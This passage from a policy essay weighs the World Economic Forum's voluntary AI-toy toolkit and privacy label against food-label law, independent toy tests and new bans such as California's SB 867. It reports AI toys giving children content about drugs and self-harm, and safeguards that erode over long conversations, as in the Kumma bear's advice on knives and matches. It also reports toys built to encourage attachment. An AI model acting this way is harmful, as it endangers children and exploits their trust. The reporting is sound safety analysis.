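Since December 2020, Apple has required a similar privacy label, also modelled on food labels, for new and updated apps. Developers fill in the labels at their own discretion and Apple does not validate them, according to *Longitudinal Analysis of Privacy Labels in the Apple App Store* (2022). *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022), which appeared within weeks of the toolkit, compared the labels with the apps' behaviour. Of the apps studied, 22.2 per cent were labelled as collecting no data. Among those, 80.2 per cent contained at least one tracker library, which is ready-made code that can follow users, and 68.6 per cent sent data to a known tracking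 domain the first time they started. The 68.6 per cent figure is stronger evidence of inaccurate labels, because an app can contain tracker code without using it.

Many of these developers may have made honest mistakes, since they often don't know everything that other companies' code collects. A toymaker that buys its speech recognition and language model from outside suppliers could make the same mistake. Apple can make developers fill in a label, but the Forum can't make toymakers do so, and a company with something embarrassing to disclose can leave the label off.

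Food labels work differently because the law prescribes them. The American rules, published in the eCFR, require nutrition information for all food sold for people to eat, apart from listed exemptions, and packaged food must carry it in a set format. The rules also regulate serving sizes, such as one cherry for maraschino cherries, which makes it harder for a company to improve its numbers by understating how much people eat.

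A laboratory can compare the label with the food. Under the rule quoted in OFW Law's *Declaring Small Amounts of Nutrients and Dietary Ingredients on Nutrition Labels*, a food is misbranded if it contains over 20 per cent more calories, sugar or sodium than the label declares, with an allowance for the accuracy of the laboratory's method. The European Union has required nutrition information since 13 December 2016, according to the European Commission's *Food information to consumers*. Under *Regulation (EU) No 1169/2011* (2011), companies must normally give this information in words and numbers, and may add symbols.

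The toolkit's label looks like a food label but has no comparable law behind it. For Bruno, an equivalent law would require every label to state how many days a company keeps a child's recordings, and an authority would be able to inspect the servers.

The Forum relied on commercial self-interest instead. It tells executives that they can "lead as a trusted company that delights your child users". The toolkit also warns them, in a passage that the Western Standard quotes, that they have "little more than a patchwork of regulations to guide them", and that harm to children can damage their brand. This approach has some merit. A voluntary label can appear years before a law does, and a company that treats data well has good reason to advertise it. If enough careful companies used the label, parents might start to distrust toys without one, and the remaining companies would have to adopt it.

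But parents would have to recognise the label and believe it. If a careless company can print the same six lines as a careful one, the careful company gains nothing from its extra work. The advantage the Forum promises therefore depends on outside checks, which the Forum left optional. Reputation also matters less to new companies, and the market was likely to attract them. In July 2022, the Forum cited a forecast that the market would reach 107 billion dollars by 2030.

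A company that prints a false label could still get into trouble under general laws against deceiving customers if an authority found out. That gives the voluntary label some force, but it also gives a cautious company a reason not to print one.

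## How the toolkit was received and how later AI toys compare with it

News coverage of the toolkit was mostly descriptive. The Western Standard listed its parts, then revisited 2017 MIT research in which 26 children aged three to ten talked to devices such as Amazon's Alexa. MIT had complained that Mattel did not plan to study how Aristotle, its voice assistant for children, affected their development. The toolkit would have to persuade companies like Mattel, but the article did not discuss whether voluntary advice could.

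AI4Europe, an online catalogue of AI resources, lists the World Economic Forum's toolkit as self-paced material on AI ethics, but the listing is not evidence that anyone has used it.

The warmest response came from SoapBox Labs, a speech-recognition company, which called the toolkit "much-awaited". In its article, the company explained the FIRST principles and then presented its own product as an example of them. It had trained the software on the voices of children from 193 countries, and PRIVO, an outside organisation, certified that it complied with European and American privacy law. The company ended the article by inviting readers to add the software to their own products.

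SoapBox had worked with PRIVO since 2013, nine years before the toolkit came out. The toolkit gave the company a new way to describe what it already did. The article does not mention any change the company made because of the toolkit, or whether SoapBox would use the label.

### What the Forum published next

ChatGPT appeared eight months after the toolkit. In August 2023 the Forum published *How will generative AI affect children?*, an article by UNICEF's Steven Vosloo. He cited a small American poll in which 58 per cent of 12- to 18-year-olds had used ChatGPT, compared with 30 per cent of their parents. He named the toolkit and UNICEF's guidance as starting points, and said that people would have to interpret existing policies in new contexts and that new guidance and regulations might be needed.

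Three World Economic Forum articles from early 2026 discuss children and AI without mentioning the toolkit. The first, *How can we centre children's best interests with safe and responsible innovation* (January 2026), argues that technology platforms still profit from attention rather than from children's wellbeing. This is hard to reconcile with the toolkit's reliance on commercial self-interest. It also calls for limits on how human an AI product may seem.

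In March, the Forum published *With AI, children risk learning to be human from a machine*, an opinion piece by Todd Grindal, who heads the education division of the research institute SRI. He expects speech recognition to improve until toddlers can hold long conversations with machines. He compares this to a 1930s experiment in which two parents raised a young chimpanzee alongside their baby son. They stopped after nine months because the boy had begun to behave like the chimpanzee. The experiment involved only one boy, and a talking toy differs from a chimpanzee, but Grindal's proposals don't depend on the comparison. He suggests standards that would require AI companions for young children to disclose that they are not human, and limits on the data they collect.

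The other March article, the World Economic Forum's *How to design safer digital systems for children*, does mention the Forum's earlier work. It names the 2019 report on the Generation AI workshop and the digital safety coalition that the Forum launched in 2021, but not the toolkit. It says that keeping children safe "cannot fall to parents, teachers, or trust and safety teams alone", and notes that regulators increasingly expect companies to accept a duty of care, as the 2018 workshop had proposed. None of the three articles mentions that the Forum has written practical advice for toymakers, but they express their authors' views, so they don't show that the Forum has abandoned the toolkit.

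### Two tests of talking toys

By then, parents could buy toys much like the imaginary bear Bruno. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, tested three of them: Grem, Bondu and Miko 3. According to its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), testers set up accounts for children aged 6 to 13, asked the toys prepared questions and played with them freely. The researchers judged the answers by the organisation's own rubric for age-appropriateness, and reviewed the toys' privacy policies and parental controls.

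They rated 27 per cent of the toys' outputs as unsuitable for children, including content about self-harm and drugs, risky advice and unsafe role-play. The toys handled open prejudice better, often responding to a stereotype with "That's not true" or a reminder to be kind. Common Sense Media judged the toys an unacceptable risk on six of its eight rating principles, a high risk on data use and a moderate risk on fairness. It advised against AI toys for children aged five and under, and urged caution up to the age of 12.

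The 27 per cent figure is probably higher than the rate a family would hear at home, because testers who ask about drugs will get more unsuitable answers than a child who asks for a story about a lion. Common Sense Media compares it with a poll in which only 4 per cent of parents whose children used AI toys reported an inappropriate remark, and concludes that the true rate is much higher. But the two figures are not directly comparable, since the first is a share of answers and the second a share of parents. A more useful result from the same poll is that 33 per cent of these parents were unsure whether the toy had said anything inappropriate.

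The online version, Common Sense Media's *AI Toys*, describes other faults:

- Some toys listened all the time, and some shared data with other companies.
- Alerts about risky content, which parents were supposed to get in real time, arrived late.
- Words were missing from the transcripts for parents, with no explanation.
- When testers said that they were hurt or scared, one toy might suggest talking to an adult while another treated it as a game.
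- Some companies promoted their toy as a constant companion but limited free use to 30 hours a month, so a child who had grown fond of it could lose it if the family didn't pay.

The second study, from the University of Cambridge, looked at how young children play with such a toy. *New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards* (2026), from CHIA, an AI research centre at the university, dates the study to 13 March 2026 and calls it the first systematic study of how these toys influence early development. The researchers filmed 14 children at London children's centres playing with Gabbo, a soft toy from Curio, which also sells Grem (University of Cambridge, *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*). They then interviewed each child and a parent, using a drawing activity to prompt conversation. They also surveyed people who work with young children and held focus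 groups and workshops, including with 19 leaders of children's charities.

The project covered development up to the age of five and focused on disadvantaged areas. When a three-year-old told the AI toy Gabbo "I'm sad", it misheard, answered that it was "a happy little bot" and asked what they should talk about next. When a five-year-old told it "I love you", it responded with a reminder to "ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided". A three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, and Gabbo replied that it couldn't open the present and changed the subject. It also mistook parents' voices for the child's and did badly when several people played together.

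Children hugged and kissed the toy. Emily Goodacre, one of the two researchers, cautioned that this might only reflect a vivid imagination, since children also hug toys that can't talk. She was concerned that a child might tell the toy about a problem instead of telling an adult, and get no comfort from either. Most parents and educators thought such toys could help children learn to communicate.

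The study involved only 14 children and one toy, so it can't establish how often these failures happen or whether they do lasting harm. The researchers kept it small so they could watch the play closely. It shows how real children reacted, which Common Sense Media's figures don't. Both studies found that these toys encourage children to treat them as friends.

### Which faults would the label have revealed?

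Each of these faults falls under at least one of the FIRST principles, but parents would have learned about only a few of them from the toolkit's label.

| Fault | Closest principle | Would parents learn of it from the label? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers about drugs, self-harm or risky behaviour | Safe | No |
| Poor replies to a child's feelings, and trouble with pretend play | Responsible | No |
| Features that encourage attachment | Safe | No |
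| Trouble with accents and young children's speech | Fair and Inclusive | At most which languages the toy understands |
| Constant listening | Transparent | They would learn of the microphone, but perhaps not that it is always on |
| Sharing data with other companies | Transparent | Yes, if the company gives a full answer |
| Late alerts and incomplete transcripts | Transparent | No |
| A cuddly toy marked 13+ but advertised with children aged three to eight | Responsible | No, they would read "13+" |

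The last row is based on Common Sense Media's finding that some toys carried a higher age rating than their advertising suggested. A label could make this worse, because a company could print "13+" under the age heading and then point to it if a five-year-old was harmed.

The people who wrote the principles evidently foresaw the kinds of harm that testers later found, but their label leaves out what a toy says. Neither study shows whether the toymakers had read the toolkit, so the results test its approach but not its influence on these companies.

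The Cambridge researchers also call for new labelling standards and for safety kitemarks, British symbols showing that a product has met an independent body's standard. A parent who saw a kitemark on Gabbo would not have to interpret six lines of facts or trust Curio to have filled them in correctly. Deciding what a toy must do to earn one is the hard part, but a standards body could start with the researchers' own examples, by telling each toy "I'm sad" in a three-year-old's voice and checking whether it acknowledges the sadness.

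Some of their other recommendations repeat the toolkit's, such as testing toys with children and consulting specialists before a launch. They go further than the toolkit in recommending limits on how far a toy may encourage a child to befriend it or confide in it, and tighter control over outside companies' access to AI models. Controlling access could stop a careless toymaker earlier, because a company can't sell a toy that depends on a language model if it can't get one.

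### The argument over voluntary guidance

Voluntary guidance leaves companies to judge their own products and parents to notice what the companies miss. Both studies suggest that parents are badly placed to do this. A third of the parents in Common Sense Media's poll didn't know whether the toy had said something unsuitable. Nearly half of the early-years practitioners in the Cambridge survey didn't know where to find reliable information on AI safety for young children, and parents are unlikely to find it more easily.

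In *Reclaiming AI for the next generation*, from the children's rights charity 5Rights Foundation, the charity's chair, Beeban Kidron, calls it a mistake to let "a handful of dominant tech companies" decide what is good for children.

Defenders of guidance can point out that it arrives sooner than law. The toolkit came out more than four years before California banned AI chatbot toys, so a toymaker that wanted to behave well in 2022 had something to work from. Defenders could also argue that guidance helps shape later laws, but that is harder to support here. The text of the California law doesn't mention the toolkit, and it takes its central definition from the state's existing rules on chatbots.

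The charity 5Rights Foundation published its *Children & AI Design Code* in 2025. The code sets out criteria that an AI system must meet, describes the risks to children, and gives a checklist for each stage of the system's life. It covers any AI that affects children, including systems they never see. The named contributors include academics, a barrister, a former deputy information commissioner and two directors from the IEEE's standards body, while others chose to remain anonymous. By contrast, the Forum's partners in Generation AI included companies such as LEGO and Salesforce.

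Both organisations ask companies to adopt their guidance. The more important difference is that the 5Rights Foundation also wants legislators and regulators to write the provisions of its code into law. Until they do, toymakers can ignore the code, as they can the toolkit.

### Laws on AI toys

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, bans "voice-activated toys that encourage dangerous behaviour in children", according to *What happens when the toy talks back?*, a commentary from Brookings, an American research organisation. The act also treats AI for education as high-risk, so companies must evaluate it before and after release. The ban would clearly cover a toy that urged a child to play with matches, but not Gabbo's answer to the sad three-year-old, which was unhelpful without encouraging anything dangerous.

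In the US Congress, members of both parties have proposed rules for chatbots. According to Brookings, the GUARD Act would ban companies from providing AI companions to minors. In June 2026, Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff presented the SAFE KIDS Act, a federal framework for chatbots and child safety, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). A month later, Senators Kim and Husted introduced a bill that would require parental safeguards and ban chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

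The Addictive Design Act, also from July, covers design in more detail. IANS's *US bill targets addictive AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the bill would keep minors away from chatbots with potentially addictive features, including the use of personal information from earlier conversations. A toy bear that remembers what a child told it last week has that feature, but whether the bill would apply to the toy depends on how the bill defines a chatbot.

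California went furthest by banning the manufacture and sale of toys that include a companion chatbot. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the ban, Senate Bill 867, on 10 September 2026. The text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), defines a toy as a physical product designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16, so labelling a toy 13+ does not exempt it. A companion chatbot is an AI system that gives human-like answers and can meet a person's social needs, including by keeping up a relationship over several conversations. The law therefore targets simulated friendship, which had no heading on the toolkit's label. A company might try to avoid the ban by removing the toy's memory, and a court would then have to decide whether a toy without memory can still meet a child's social needs.

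The ban expires on 1 January 2031. Senator Steve Padilla's office calls it a four-year moratorium in *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*, which implies that it starts at the beginning of 2027. The Assembly voted 74 to 1 for the final version, according to LegiScan's *CA SB867* (2026).

Newsom signed 12 other child-safety bills that day. One limits how long minors may talk to chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). The toolkit had recommended alerts in general. Under the new law, a company that fails to act could face legal liability.

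### Is a ban better than guidance?

Padilla, who wrote the toy bill, argued that parents rely on safety laws for other toys and that a pause would give the state time to "get these protections right". But the law doesn't assign anyone to write the standards meant to replace the pause. The Reason Foundation objected in *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* that lawmakers will still have to decide how to regulate these toys when the ban ends. It also complained that an earlier version of the bill, which applied to products for anyone under 18, could include tutoring tools. Legislators lowered the age to 16 before passing the bill but did not address the first objection.

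Sameer Hinduja, who studies how young people use technology, admits in *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer* (2026) that his field knows very little about AI toys, and he thinks the ban will keep it from knowing any more in 2031. This seems too pessimistic, because researchers can still study toys that companies sell elsewhere, as the Cambridge team did in London, though they will find fewer Californian families to follow over several years.

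His better argument is about Kumma, a teddy bear that the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund tested in 2025. The bear told testers where to find knives, explained step by step how to light a match and talked in sexually explicit terms. Its safeguards worked at first but failed as the conversation went on. After US PIRG published the results, the company withdrew the bear and carried out a safety audit. No law forced it to, which shows that a voluntary system can work when outsiders test the toys and publish what they find. But the toolkit left that kind of testing optional, and Kumma was already on sale when US PIRG tested it, so families could have bought the bear before anyone knew what it would say.

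Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues more broadly for a lighter approach, with transparency, parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms. She warns that nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety could leave companies with rules that differ from state to state. A single national standard would solve that problem, and it could be strict. For toys, it would need to require testing in long conversations, since a few quick questions would not have revealed Kumma's problems.
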